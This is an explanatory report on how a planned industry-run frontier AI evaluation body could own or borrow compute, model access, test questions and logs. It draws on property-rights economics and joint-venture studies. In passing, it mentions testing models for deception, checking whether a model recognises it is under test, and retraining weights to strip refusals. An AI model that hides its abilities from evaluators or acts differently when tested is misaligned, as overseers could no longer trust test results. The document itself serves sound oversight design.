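# Who should own the assets of a shared AI evaluation body: compute, models, data and separation from member firms

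## What is a jointly governed AI evaluation body, and what does it need to work?

A jointly governed AI evaluation body is an organisation that tests AI models, or sets the rules for testing them, and has several AI companies as members. Together, the members control all or part of its board, rules or budget. They usually also make the models being tested, which causes most of the difficulty. The tests, called evaluations, look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour such as deception. They mostly concern frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time.

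Besides rules, a shared evaluation body needs computing time, access to the model, test questions that were not in the model's training data, and people who can interpret the results. In AI, the company under review very often owns or controls these resources. Whether the body owns its assets or borrows them from its members therefore affects its independence as much as its budget.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

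The leading current example, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is still a plan. On 24 September 2026, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies meant to create this safety standards body on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that The Next Web had not verified it independently. However, OpenAI had said publicly on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

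The model for the Authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The planned Authority would have no such supervisor. The companies had wanted one, but a draft White House executive order stalled. Stan attributes the delay to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. 李, in a Chinese account of The Information's report (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

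The same account gives the most detail on the intended tasks. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, define what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and accredit auditors. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself. The US Commerce Department already had a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some in the group doubted that it had enough resources and wanted to add more tests to those it runs.

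What the body needs depends on whether it runs its own tests. A body that only writes standards and accredits auditors can manage with capable staff and a safe place for documents, but one that also runs tests needs computers, models and secret questions as well.

Membership is also undecided. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably stay outside the first round of evaluations, though a sufficiently capable model could bring them in later. Some competitors already see the group as exclusionary. The Straits Times quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accusing the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them.

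The Authority was probably still in preparation in early November 2026, although one news aggregator has it launching formally in early October. In late September the working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive and chair, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and by 李's account nobody had yet formally approached some of them. On 14 October Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told a conference in Dublin that an international standards body of some sort would eventually be needed, The Indian Express reported in *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*. That would be an odd remark if Google had just opened one, although he may have had a different, international body in mind. On 2 November *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) still described Google's idea of an industry-funded body as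 a proposal. None of this amounts to a denial of the launch by the companies.

### What Hassabis and Google proposed

The plan grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. He called for an American standards body modeled on FINRA, under federal oversight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* adds from an interview that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

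He writes that funding would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", to attract first-rate technical staff and to pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires. He does not say how the body should get that computing power. His wording would allow it to buy machines with members' money, rent them, or accept free time on machines that a member owns.

He proposes that developers at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved useful, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. He also doesn't specify what "share" means. It could mean giving the testers an account through which they send the model questions, or giving them a full copy of it.

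Hassabis describes a transfer of control only for the tests. The body would at first write them in consultation with the laboratories and update them perhaps every quarter. Eventually it should be able to create held-out tests, which developers never see, independently of the laboratories to prevent overfitting. A developer who knows the questions can tune a model to them, even without meaning to, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the model would do on anything else.

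Google had proposed a more cautious scheme in June, a month before the essay. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, with independent directors and industry representatives on its board. The industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google accepts a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training as a first criterion for a frontier model, until someone writes a better definition based on what a model can do.

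In FARO's first phase, established audit firms would check once a year whether each company had followed its own published safety framework, and FARO itself would do no testing. The auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, such as model cards (a developer's technical summary of a model). The company could respond to the findings and propose a plan to fix problems before the auditors finished their report, which they would then send to FARO in confidence. Before each major release, the developer would attest that it had followed its framework. Audits of the models would begin later, once FARO had adopted technical standards for them. Google wants FARO to keep a repository of standards and benchmarks and to pay market-rate salaries, but Google's frontier proposals do not include computers for FARO to run tests on.

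The Standards Authority could still follow roughly either of these two designs. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that a company that proposes the rules also helps to define what counts as an AI problem, and this objection applies to both designs. The three founders also want different things from the state. According to a comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic favours a government agency with power to block a release, OpenAI would build up CAISI as the central testing body, and Google prefers that developers certify their own models to FARO.

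### How it differs from a forum, a non-profit and a public institute

Three other kinds of organisation do neighbouring work, and news coverage easily runs them together.

| Kind of body | Who governs it | Who pays | Whose models it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly governed body (the planned Standards Authority) | Several developers, perhaps with independent directors | Mostly the industry, in Hassabis's proposal | Its members', if it tests at all |
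| Industry forum (Frontier Model Forum) | Its member companies | Its member companies | None; members exchange research and agree on good practice |
| Independent non-profit (METR) | Its own board | Mostly donors | Those of developers who agree to it |
| Public institute (UK AI Security Institute) | A government | Taxpayers | Those of developers, mostly by agreement |

The three companies behind the Authority already share a safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which was founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to 李, the Authority would have a stronger role in enforcement than the Forum, and perhaps a direct role in testing. A person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another institution.

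METR, an American research group that measures what AI systems can do unaided, has no member companies and so does not depend on their votes. (Its head, Beth Barnes, was on the working group's list of possible scientific advisers.) Its weak point is access, because an outside group that is free to reach its own conclusions may still have nothing to test. Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), observed that the big AI companies promote independent evaluators but can limit their access and dispense with their evaluations.

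Public institutes are funded by taxpayers and need no votes from industry. The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. This is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, which puts the British figure near $80 million. A public institute can be independent of the companies but still face pressure from the government. Former officials told Associated Press that the government had recently asked the American centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to suit the technology industry.

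A jointly governed body should get better access than an outside evaluator, because its members have agreed to the arrangement and have a say in it. For the same reason, its findings about those members carry less weight than an outsider's, unless something separates the people who make the findings from the people who own the models.

### Owning an asset, having a right to it, and using it by permission

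An evaluation requires six kinds of asset: computing power, access to the model, test questions, software with an environment to run it in, staff, and records. For most of these, a body can own the asset, have a contractual right to use it, or use it with the owner's permission. An owner decides every use that no contract has settled in advance, a power that economists call residual control rights. Under a contractual right, the owner has promised the body certain uses of the asset, and the body can go to a court or an arbitrator if the owner breaks that promise. If the body only has permission, it can use the asset for as long as the owner is willing.

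The difference is clearest with computing power. A body that owns its machines can repeat a worrying test at any time without having to explain why. A body that rents is entitled to a set number of hours, and the provider decides anything the contract doesn't cover, such as who gets priority in a shortage. A member may also donate computing time as in-kind support (goods or services instead of money), but without a binding commitment, the member can stop at any time. Google, one of the Authority's founders, sells cloud computing, so even an ordinary commercial lease could leave a founder in control of the machines.

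A test question loses its value once a developer has seen it, even if the body owns it outright. If an outside author licenses questions to the body, the licence must also stop the author from selling them to developers. Questions on loan from a member are the worst case, whatever the terms of the loan, because one of the companies being tested already knows them. Who writes the questions therefore matters as much as who owns them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four arrangements: a government writes the tests, a government works with contractors, third parties write them on grants, or the AI companies write them. It warns of a conflict of interest when companies assess their own models. A body controlled by several companies is closest to the fourth arrangement, except that rivals can watch one another.

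The software feeds tasks to the model, gives it tools and scores what it does. To test AI agents, which act in many steps without a human prompt at each one, testers also need a sealed environment where the agent can do no harm outside. Much of this software can be open source, which is nearly as good as owning it because nobody can take back a copy the body already has. But if a member hosts the environment, that member may be able to change it between tests or watch a test as it runs.

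The body can't own its staff, and the nearest equivalent is to employ them directly, which is what Google has in mind with market-rate salaries. An audit firm under contract owes the body a defined piece of work, and its people may also have member firms as clients. Engineers on loan from a member bring rare knowledge, but the member can recall them, and they know it will decide their next promotion.

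Records are easy to forget in a founding agreement. They include the scores, the final reports and the full log of what the model did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed by Associated Press, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. If the booking is right, a check of the result marks the task as solved, even though the log may show that the agent made a serious mistake along the way. If the log stays on the developer's server and the body can only view it, the developer chooses how much the body sees. With its own copy, the body can also go back to the log a year later to answer a new question. It still needs a separate agreement to publish the log, which may contain a member's trade secrets.

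### Three levels of access to the model

The model is the asset a shared body is least likely to own. The developer has spent its money producing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds them can run and alter the model. The body will normally have either a right to use the model or only permission to use it, and either can come at three levels.

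Black-box access means that testers send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. They can ask ten thousand questions and count the right answers, but this access is not enough to interpret a refusal. A model that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen may be unable to produce the explanation, or able to produce it but refusing, and the two cases can look the same from outside. Testers also cannot easily confirm that the model they are testing is the one the developer will release.

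With grey-box access, outside testers also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word or the working text it produces before its answer. Hassabis wants developers to keep that working text readable by humans so that others can follow a model's reasoning, but this helps outside testers only if the developer shows them the text.

White-box access covers a model's weights and all its internal workings. Testers can retrain the model to remove its refusals and measure what it can do without them, or search its internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. If they also hold a copy, they can do this on any machine powerful enough to run it. But someone could steal any additional copy, and a developer cannot recall a stolen model. Members therefore have a legitimate reason to refuse the most informative kind of access, and an outsider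 will struggle to tell whether a member is refusing for that reason or for a bad one.

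## What does economic theory say about who should own the assets?

The economic theory of ownership starts from the idea that no contract can cover everything. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) used this idea to explain why a firm would buy another firm instead of signing a contract with it. The buyer gains residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

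In their simplest case, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so the owner of the press decides whether it happens. An evaluation body would be in the publisher's position if its contract covered one round of tests on a member's model and it wanted a second round after seeing something worrying.

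Ownership in this sense is separate from payment. Grossman and Hart compare insurance agents who own the list of their clients with agents whose company owns it. The company can pay both kinds on commission, but only the first kind controls the list. Similarly, the members of an evaluation body could pay for everything it uses and own none of it.

Control matters most after someone has invested. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years later the plant needs coal with less ash, which the contract doesn't cover. The mine can charge a great deal for switching because coal from elsewhere is expensive to bring in. Economists call this hold-up, and it does harm by discouraging investment. A plant owner who foresees it may instead build halfway between several mines, where transport costs more but the plant doesn't depend on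 any one mine.

Buying the mine would protect the plant, but it would give the mine's manager less reason to look for better ways of digging. As an employee, she would need permission to try them and might have to give up part of the gain. Any transfer of control strengthens one side's incentive and weakens the other's. A developer spends far more on a frontier AI model than any evaluator spends on tests, and it would have much less reason to build models if it expected to lose control of them. On these grounds, the developer should own the model, and the evaluation body should look for other ways to protect itself.

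### A test that costs 6 and yields 10

Suppose a test costs the body 6 to build and is worth 10 to it if it runs. The test needs access to a member's model, and the member can refuse once the test is ready. By then the body has spent the 6, so the two sides bargain over the full 10. If they split it equally, the body gets 5 and loses 1 overall. It foresees this and doesn't build the test, even though the test is worth more than it costs. If the member guarantees access beforehand, the body builds the test, keeps the full 10 and gains 4.

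For its share, the member could ask for a narrower test, a later date or a gentler summary instead of money. The arithmetic is the same if the concession halves the test's value to the body.

An advance payment can sometimes solve the problem. If the member paid the body 2 at the start, the body would end up with 1 and the member with 3, and both would be better off than without the test. Hart points out that this works only where the parties can write the investment itself into the contract. A court can check that a test exists, but it will find it much harder to check how hard the staff looked for weaknesses that nobody had thought of. So a generous annual budget from the members covers the cost of building tests but doesn't fully remove hold-up, because the staff still decide how much ingenuity to put into a test that a member may later block.

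Each additional veto shrinks the body's share of a test's value, so fewer tests are worth building. Suppose three members can each block the test, perhaps because a rule requires every founder to approve it. The body and the three members then divide the 10 equally, and the body gets 2.5. In general, if a test is worth *V* and *n* members can each block it, equal division leaves the body *V*/(*n* + 1), and it will build the test only if the cost is lower than that. With three vetoes, it would drop every test that costs more than a quarter of its value.

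*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) provides a basis for equal division. It uses the Shapley value, a rule that gives each party the average of what it adds when the parties join a group in random order. If all four parties must agree, only the last to join adds anything. Each is last a quarter of the time, so each receives a quarter of the total.

Other bargaining rules would give different numbers, and John Moore concedes in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986* that the theory's predictions can change radically with the bargaining game. But the conclusion of the example above holds as long as a party's share of a fixed gain shrinks when more people have to consent, which Hart and Moore expect of any reasonable bargain.

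### When a test needs both a computer and the model

Most tests need at least two assets, a computer and a model. Economists call them strictly complementary if neither is useful for testing without the other. The table applies the same equal division to a test worth 10, ignoring ordinary rent for the computer. A host is "irreplaceable" if the body cannot find a substitute in time.

| Owner of the computer | Control of the model | What the body gets |
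|---|---|---|
| Irreplaceable outside host | Member can refuse | 3.3 |
| Member | Member can refuse | 5 |
| Body | Member can refuse | 5 |
| Irreplaceable outside host | Public weights | 5 |
| Body | Public weights | 10 |

If the body takes over the member's computer but not the model, it gains no bargaining power. The computer produces no results without the model, so the body still needs the member's agreement and still gets nothing if the talks fail. It would therefore still not build a test that costs 6.

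Buying out an irreplaceable outside host helps, because it removes one party from the bargain. But the body rarely needs to do this. If it can choose among several cloud companies, none of them can demand a share of the gain, and the body pays the market rent.

Hart and Moore conclude that strictly complementary assets should have one owner. They illustrate this with a yacht whose galley belongs to the chef and whose hull belongs to the skipper. Anyone who wants to use the yacht has to bargain with both. Giving the chef the whole yacht helps the chef and the customer without weakening the skipper's incentives, because the skipper had to deal with the chef either way.

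For a model that a member will not hand over, this result favours testing on the member's own machines, which is the arrangement a sceptical outsider would trust least. The conflict arises because the theory is based only on how much people invest and how much value they create together, and leaves out whether anyone believes the test results.

Strict complementarity is also an extreme case. A body with its own computers can develop tests on other models, rehearse them and analyse old logs while a member is still deciding whether to provide its model. The computers therefore have some value without the member's model, though not for the test that requires it.

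When a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer refuse access, so the body needs only a computer to test it. Owning one raises the body's return from 5 to 10 if it would otherwise depend on a host it could not replace. *Reputation and Ownership of Public Goods*, by Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis, analyses a similar case, called common ownership, in which no owner can restrict another's access. Computers are therefore worth most to the body for testing open models, which come largely from firms that would probably stay outside the planned Authority's first round.

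Even with a copy of a member's private weights, the body might still depend on that member. Hart observes that buying a coal mine would be worth little if only its present manager could run it, since she could then demand a huge raise for following the new owner's orders. The body would have a similar problem if it held the weights but needed the member's engineers to make the model work.

### The case against joint ownership

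Members could also own the computers or the question bank together. Hart and Moore's basic model is an argument against this if each owner would have a veto.

Two firms might both need one machine to profit from their own efforts, but not need each other's help. If each can veto the machine's use, each keeps only half of the return on any extra effort, because it must win the other's consent. If firm A owns the machine outright, A keeps its whole return and B still keeps half, so A's incentive is stronger and B's is unchanged. The same reasoning applies to larger groups. When several firms hold vetoes, some ways of dividing the firms into two sides leave neither side able to use the asset alone. Giving the asset to one side then strengthens at least one firm's incentive without weakening any other's.

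This objection applies much less to majority voting. With three equal firms in the same situation, each keeps one-third of the return on its own effort under unanimity and two-thirds under a simple majority. Hart and Moore recommend majority control when more than half of a group of key people are needed to make an asset productive. They also apply it to an oil pipeline that serves several refineries, and note that real pipeline owners often hold stakes in line with their use. Allocating votes by use would be awkward for an evaluation body, since the firm with the most models under test would get the most votes.

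Hart and Moore conclude that outsiders should have no control rights wherever ownership can be assigned at random. They calculate the returns when two firms share a machine. If one firm owns it, that firm keeps the full return on its effort and the other keeps half. If a neutral third party has the casting vote, each firm keeps two-thirds, which is more even. Tossing a coin for ownership does better still, giving each firm three-quarters on average, because no outsider takes a share.

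Hassabis wants a majority of directors to be independent, and independent directors would be outsiders of this kind. But the argument applies only weakly to them, because a director on a fixed fee does not bargain for a share of each test's value.

The case against vetoes also depends on the basic model's assumption that people invest only in their own skills, which fits an evaluation body badly. Hart and Moore admit in a footnote that the result may fail if people invest in the asset itself, as when two people build something together for sale. If one of them owned it, the other would have no reason to work on it. Contributors to a question bank or a piece of testing software improve the asset itself, so joint ownership may give several members a reason to contribute.

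### When joint ownership can be best

Later economists found further exceptions by changing one assumption at a time. *Reputation And The Allocation Of Ownership* (Halonen, 2002) drops the assumption that the parties deal with each other only once. An arrangement that works badly after a quarrel can then be useful, because the prospect of being stuck with it discourages quarrels. The same arrangement also increases what a party can gain by cheating, so it could help or harm cooperation overall. Halonen finds joint ownership best when investment is inelastic, meaning the parties invest much the same amount whatever share of the return they expect. If they can renegotiate ownership after a breakdown, the deterrent is weaker, but joint ownership remains best under a wide range of conditions.

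The founders of a shared evaluation body would presumably expect to deal with each other for years. A question bank that any of them could freeze might therefore keep them cooperating, as long as they all want to keep using it. But a firm that would rather not be tested loses little by freezing it.

Besides investments in the relationship, Cai (2003) allows for general investments, which keep their value outside it. According to the summary in *Joint Ventures as a Commitment Device Against Lobbies* (Berardi and Seabright, 2010), the parties can reach efficient levels of investment in the relationship when the two kinds of investment are substitutes, but the usual case against joint ownership returns when they are complements. For a member's safety engineers, the two are substitutes if time spent on the shared tests is taken from the member's private ones. They are complements if work on one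 makes the engineers better at the other, which seems at least as likely.

Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2003), in *Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights in Dynamic R&D Alliances*, model partners who choose how much know-how to disclose to each other as well as how hard to work. Joint ownership can then be best, because a partner risks less by disclosing what it knows if the other cannot exploit the shared asset alone. This is relevant to tests that require a member to explain how someone broke its safeguards. The argument doesn't cover the risk that a rival uses the same information in its own products, which it could do without owning any of the body's assets.

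Berardi and Seabright add that a joint venture helps protect a project's cash from the parent companies' other divisions. When a project starts to earn money, those divisions want the cash, often just when the project most needs it for further investment. In a joint venture, any payment to one parent requires a matching payment to the others, which makes it more expensive to take cash out of the project.

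An evaluation body might get some protection in the same way. A member's sales division could not easily win back part of the testing budget if every rival then received the same. The protection fails when all the members want the same thing, such as an easier test, because equal treatment then gives it to everyone. A member has a reason to object to favours for a rival, but perhaps not to favours for the whole industry.

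### Access as a source of power, and the cost of unlike owners

Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), argue that power can come from access to a critical resource, meaning the ability to use or work with it, as well as from owning it. Someone with access can specialise, become hard to replace, and then bargain by threatening to withdraw those skills. Owning the resource can even weaken the incentive to specialise. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) list this paper among extensions of the theory in which taking assets away from someone can improve that person's incentives.

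A body that cannot own the models may still have some leverage over developers. Evaluators who work with a developer's systems for several years may learn things about them that no newcomer could find in a month, and the developer would then lose something by shutting them out. But the evaluators would also depend on the developer. Skills that fit only one company's systems are worth little once that company withdraws access, and evaluators who know this may hesitate to offend it. A body whose staff learn methods that work on several members' models would be less vulnerable to this pressure.

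In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann counted making decisions together as one of the main costs of ownership. This cost is low when the owners want much the same thing, as farmers selling the same crop through a cooperative usually do. It rises when their interests differ, because meetings take longer, factions form, and the group that wins a vote can make choices that are bad for the owners as a whole.

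By this standard the Authority's founders are not ideal co-owners. They sell competing models and disagree about how much power the state should have over releases. Google, as a cloud provider, might also gain if the body rented machines instead of buying them. Admitting Meta or developers of open models would answer some of the complaints about a cartel but make the owners even less alike. Hansmann's argument favours having members make few decisions together. They could agree on a budget and a general remit for several years, and let the staff decide which test to run on which model.

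Majority voting is somewhat at odds with Hansmann's concern. It prevents one member from blocking a test, but it also lets two members impose a costly test on the third. If the third member has little say over what the tests cover, it may stop contributing.

### When a member can lose from the result

All of this assumes that everyone involved gains something from the asset. The chef, the skipper and the customer all want the voyage to happen, but a member whose model is being tested may not want the test to happen, since an adverse finding can delay a release, frighten customers or lead to a lawsuit.

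If the member expects the test from the earlier example, worth 10 and already built, to do 7 worth of damage to its business, the joint gain is only 3. An equal split leaves the body with 1.5, because the member demands 8.5 to cover its loss and its half of the gain. If the expected damage is 12, no price would be acceptable to both sides, and the member refuses.

In the model, this refusal counts as efficient because the two parties are jointly better off without the test. The people whom a dangerous model might harm are not parties to the bargain. Their losses are included only if the body counts them as its own, and even then the body has no money of its own to pay the member, because its members fund it.

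Guaranteed access therefore does more here than in the original example. It stops the member from taking a share of the gain, and it also holds the member to a test that it would now prefer to avoid. A company might make this promise before it knows how its models will perform, in return for the same promise from its rivals, since an accident with one company's model can hurt the whole industry. The promise has to be binding before a bad result is in sight, because from then on the member has an interest in avoiding the test.

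Hart describes a model by Aghion and Bolton (1992) that comes closer to this situation. Running a company gives a manager benefits, such as pursuing a vision, that she can't pass on to her investor. She also has too little money to buy off an investor who wants to shut the company down, so ordinary bargaining fails. Under some assumptions, the best solution is to let control depend on events, with the manager deciding in good times and the investor in bad ones. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) found such terms in venture capital contracts, where an investor may gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a stated level.

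A similar contract could leave a member in control of its model most of the time but give the body a right to run further tests after a defined event, such as a security incident or a training run above a certain size. Outsiders would have to be able to verify that the event had happened. Google's proposed threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is specific, but the developer usually counts the operations itself.

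A member that controls the assets can also distort which tests the body builds, even if it never refuses any. Hart and Moore consider a person who chooses what kind of skill to acquire and whose future partners include an indispensable one. If that partner also owns the asset, the person puts extra weight on skills useful only to the two of them. If somebody less essential owns it, the person chooses what is best for the whole group. Hart and Moore take this as a reason for indispensable parties not to own assets when the direction of effort matters more than the amount.

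For evaluation, what an evaluator invests in probably matters more than how much it invests. Fifty tests that help a developer improve its product cannot replace one that looks for a problem the developer hopes is not there. But an evaluator that will need the developer's goodwill next year has a reason to build the fifty. This seems to be the best economic argument for giving the body its own test questions and tools, stronger than the usual hold-up argument.

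The basic models also leave out the harm from delay. They assume that the parties always reach agreement in the end, so the only harm is underinvestment beforehand. Moore thinks waste after the investment matters even more in practice. If a developer shares a model 30 days before release and the two sides argue about access for three weeks, the body may get the access it wanted but have too little time left to run the test.

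Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, can explain why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Whoever controls an organisation exercises its rights, and Grossman and Hart treat a company's shareholders as holding control and delegating it to the board. If the members can dismiss the evaluation body's board, machines registered in the body's name are nearly the members' joint property, and any member with a veto on the board also has one over the machines.

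## What do joint ventures show about owning assets or borrowing them from the parents?

A joint venture is a business that two or more firms, called its parents, set up and control together. Its choice between owning assets and borrowing them from its parents is much the same as the one a shared evaluation body faces. There are many ventures to learn from, since firms announced about 3,000 worldwide in 2013, according to *Joint Ventures and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm* (Gattai and Natale, 2014).

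Most academic research is on the related question of how the parents divide control of the whole venture. Much of the evidence on borrowed assets comes from one consultancy.

### Control by one parent or by several

In the early 1980s the management scholar Peter Killing compared joint ventures that one parent dominated, those the parents ran together, and those the parents largely left alone. His 1983 book drew on managers' experience in both successful and unsuccessful ventures, and he reported better performance where one parent dominated. A likely reason is that a dominant parent can act faster because it doesn't need its partner's agreement.

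International joint ventures often disappointed the firms involved. An article published by the IMF (1997) illustrates this with a figure of 36 percent from Killing's 1982 study, based on the participants' own ratings. These depend on what each participant hoped for. A parent that joined to learn a technology may be content with a venture that loses money, even if its partner is not.

Bleeke and Ernst (1991) studied 49 cross-border alliances and found, contrary to the conventional wisdom of the time, that fifty-fifty ownership improved decision-making. *Collaborating to Compete*, which also reports on 49 alliances, states that two-thirds of those between equally matched, strong partners succeeded, while about 60 percent of those between unequal partners failed. Fifty-fifty ventures had the highest success rate of any ownership structure.

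The two results conflict less than they seem to, because parents with equal shares can still let one of them run the business day to day. Forty-nine alliances is also a small sample to divide into groups, since each alliance in a group of 25 accounts for four percentage points.

Bleeke and Ernst also found that alliances need freedom to adapt to changing circumstances, and that most end with one parent buying the venture. A buyout can be good for a business, but if one member of a shared testing body bought out the others, its rivals would be unlikely to keep sending it their models. The founding agreement would therefore need to settle who gets the machines, test questions and records if a member leaves.

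Later studies of control produced conflicting results. Beamish (1993) and Hebert and Beamish (1997) linked shared control to better performance, while Ding (1997), like Killing, linked dominant control to better performance. Child, Yan and Lu (1997) and Calantone and Zhao (2000) found no direct or consistently significant link between control and performance.

Part of the trouble may be that most researchers recorded only whether one parent dominated the venture or the parents shared influence. *Critical Contingencies in Joint Venture Management* objects that a parent may have a great deal of control over one function and little over another. A member of an evaluation body might likewise have no say in which tests the body runs but control the only machines that can run them. A single score for independence would hide this.

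### What equal shares protect

Of about 15,000 joint ventures announced between 1994 and 2011 with at least one US partner, 65 percent reported equal ownership by their parents, according to a database cited in *The Control and Performance of Joint Ventures* (Mantecon, Song and Luo, 2016).

In *Ownership and Control in Joint Ventures*, Hauswald and Hege (2011) studied 1,248 US joint ventures announced between 1985 and 2000. Ownership clustered at an even split and at a split in which one parent held 50 percent plus one share. To explain this, they argue that a majority owner can use its control to extract benefits for itself, so its partner, knowing this, contributes less. A parent that goes from 50 to 49 percent gives up only a fiftieth of its share of the profits but may lose all its power to block decisions, so incentives change abruptly at 50 percent.

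The data fit this account. Another version of *Ownership and Control in Joint Ventures* reports that parents prefer equal shares more strongly when one of them could easily extract value alone, regardless of the parents' other characteristics. Equal shares also become more attractive when side benefits go to one particular parent, while one-sided control becomes more attractive when the parents' resources complement each other.

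Members could exploit an evaluation body in many ways, such as by getting an early look at a rival's results or a convenient test date. On this evidence, founders of similar standing would probably insist on equal votes to protect themselves from each other. But the study shows only what parents choose, which is weaker evidence of what works best for them.

Ownership shares are a poor guide to control. Gattai and Natale describe a study by Bai, Tao and Wu (2004) of more than 200 joint venture contracts involving a Chinese partner. Many decisions required a qualified majority or unanimity, regardless of how the partners had divided the equity. Similarly, a member that pays a tenth of an evaluation body's budget could hold a veto, and this would be visible only in the contract.

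The same study gives a reason for separating the two. A parent that controls an asset can use it to benefit itself privately while reducing the venture's income. Giving that parent a larger share of the income means it loses more by doing this, but that may not be enough to deter it if the private benefit is large. Joint control then protects the other partner better than a different division of the money would. Similarly, a member that controls an evaluation body's machines could benefit privately from avoiding a damaging result, and paying a larger share of the budget would do little to discourage it.

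It is still rather uncertain how well the property-rights theory predicts real ventures. Gattai and Natale's survey covers 24 papers that explain why firms might share control even though the basic theory implies they should not. Most of these papers are purely theoretical, and few researchers have tested the predictions, largely because suitable data on individual firms are scarce. Tao and Wu (1997) did find evidence consistent with joint control in research cooperation between firms, where one partner could otherwise exploit what the other had contributed.

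Gattai and Natale (2013) tested the theory more directly in *What makes a joint venture*. They sent a questionnaire to every Italian enterprise operating in China and compared the control arrangements in the firms' joint ventures with the theory's predictions. The response rate was 60 percent, which is high for such a survey, and the results confirmed most of the predictions.

This gives the theory some support, though the evidence comes from ventures between firms of two countries and shows only how partners allocate control. The models also assume only two parties. An evaluation body with three founders, and perhaps ten members later, could have coalitions, which a two-party model cannot represent.

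### Whether shared assets earn less

Mantecon and his co-authors used accounting data and the contracts of 109 joint ventures to compare returns on assets in joint ventures with returns on assets in fully controlled subsidiaries. Assets in the ventures generally earned higher returns, which suggests that shared control is not always a burden. The exception was ventures whose contracts contained options, which are rights to buy or sell a stake on terms agreed beforehand. Their returns were similar to those of fully controlled subsidiaries.

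One possible explanation is that managers like being in charge and keep control even where sharing it would pay better. In support, Mantecon and colleagues found that ventures outperformed the parents that scored high on an index of provisions shielding managers from shareholders.

Mantecon and colleagues also found that ventures did better when one partner controlled the board, but only if the contract contained options and required a supermajority (more than a simple majority) for certain decisions. Minority partners in such ventures were more likely to buy a block of shares in the controlling partner. The researchers suggest that a firm will accept a weaker position on the board, and cooperate fully, if it has other protection against being exploited.

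The same clauses did not help ventures with evenly divided boards in this way. Partners in those ventures already have a veto, so the economists suspect that they ask for options when they doubt the venture will last and want an easy exit. A clause may reflect distrust as well as reduce it.

For a shared evaluation body, this suggests that the contract can matter as much as the number of seats. One member could host most of the computing without dominating the body if the others could remove it as host on agreed terms. But the study acknowledges that its sample is not random and consists of large ventures, although it adjusted for the possibility that firms choose joint ventures for particular kinds of project. More importantly, it compared shared control with sole control, so it doesn't distinguish a venture that owns its factory from one that leases a parent's.

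### What ventures borrow, and what they quarrel about

More than 85 percent of joint ventures depend on their parents for at least some services, according to Ankura's *The Codependency of Joint Ventures* (2021). The consultancy advises ventures and their parents, so it has a commercial reason to find problems that better contracts could fix. Its work on services draws on 39 service agreements, interviews with 30 chief executives, and its own experience as an adviser.

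A joint venture can depend on its parents even for core parts of its business. Sadara, a chemicals venture between Saudi Aramco and Dow, gets its raw materials, utilities and maintenance from Aramco or its affiliates, and marketing and technical services from Dow. Starbucks and PepsiCo's bottled coffee venture develops the products and handles production, while Starbucks buys and roasts the beans and PepsiCo bottles and distributes the drinks.

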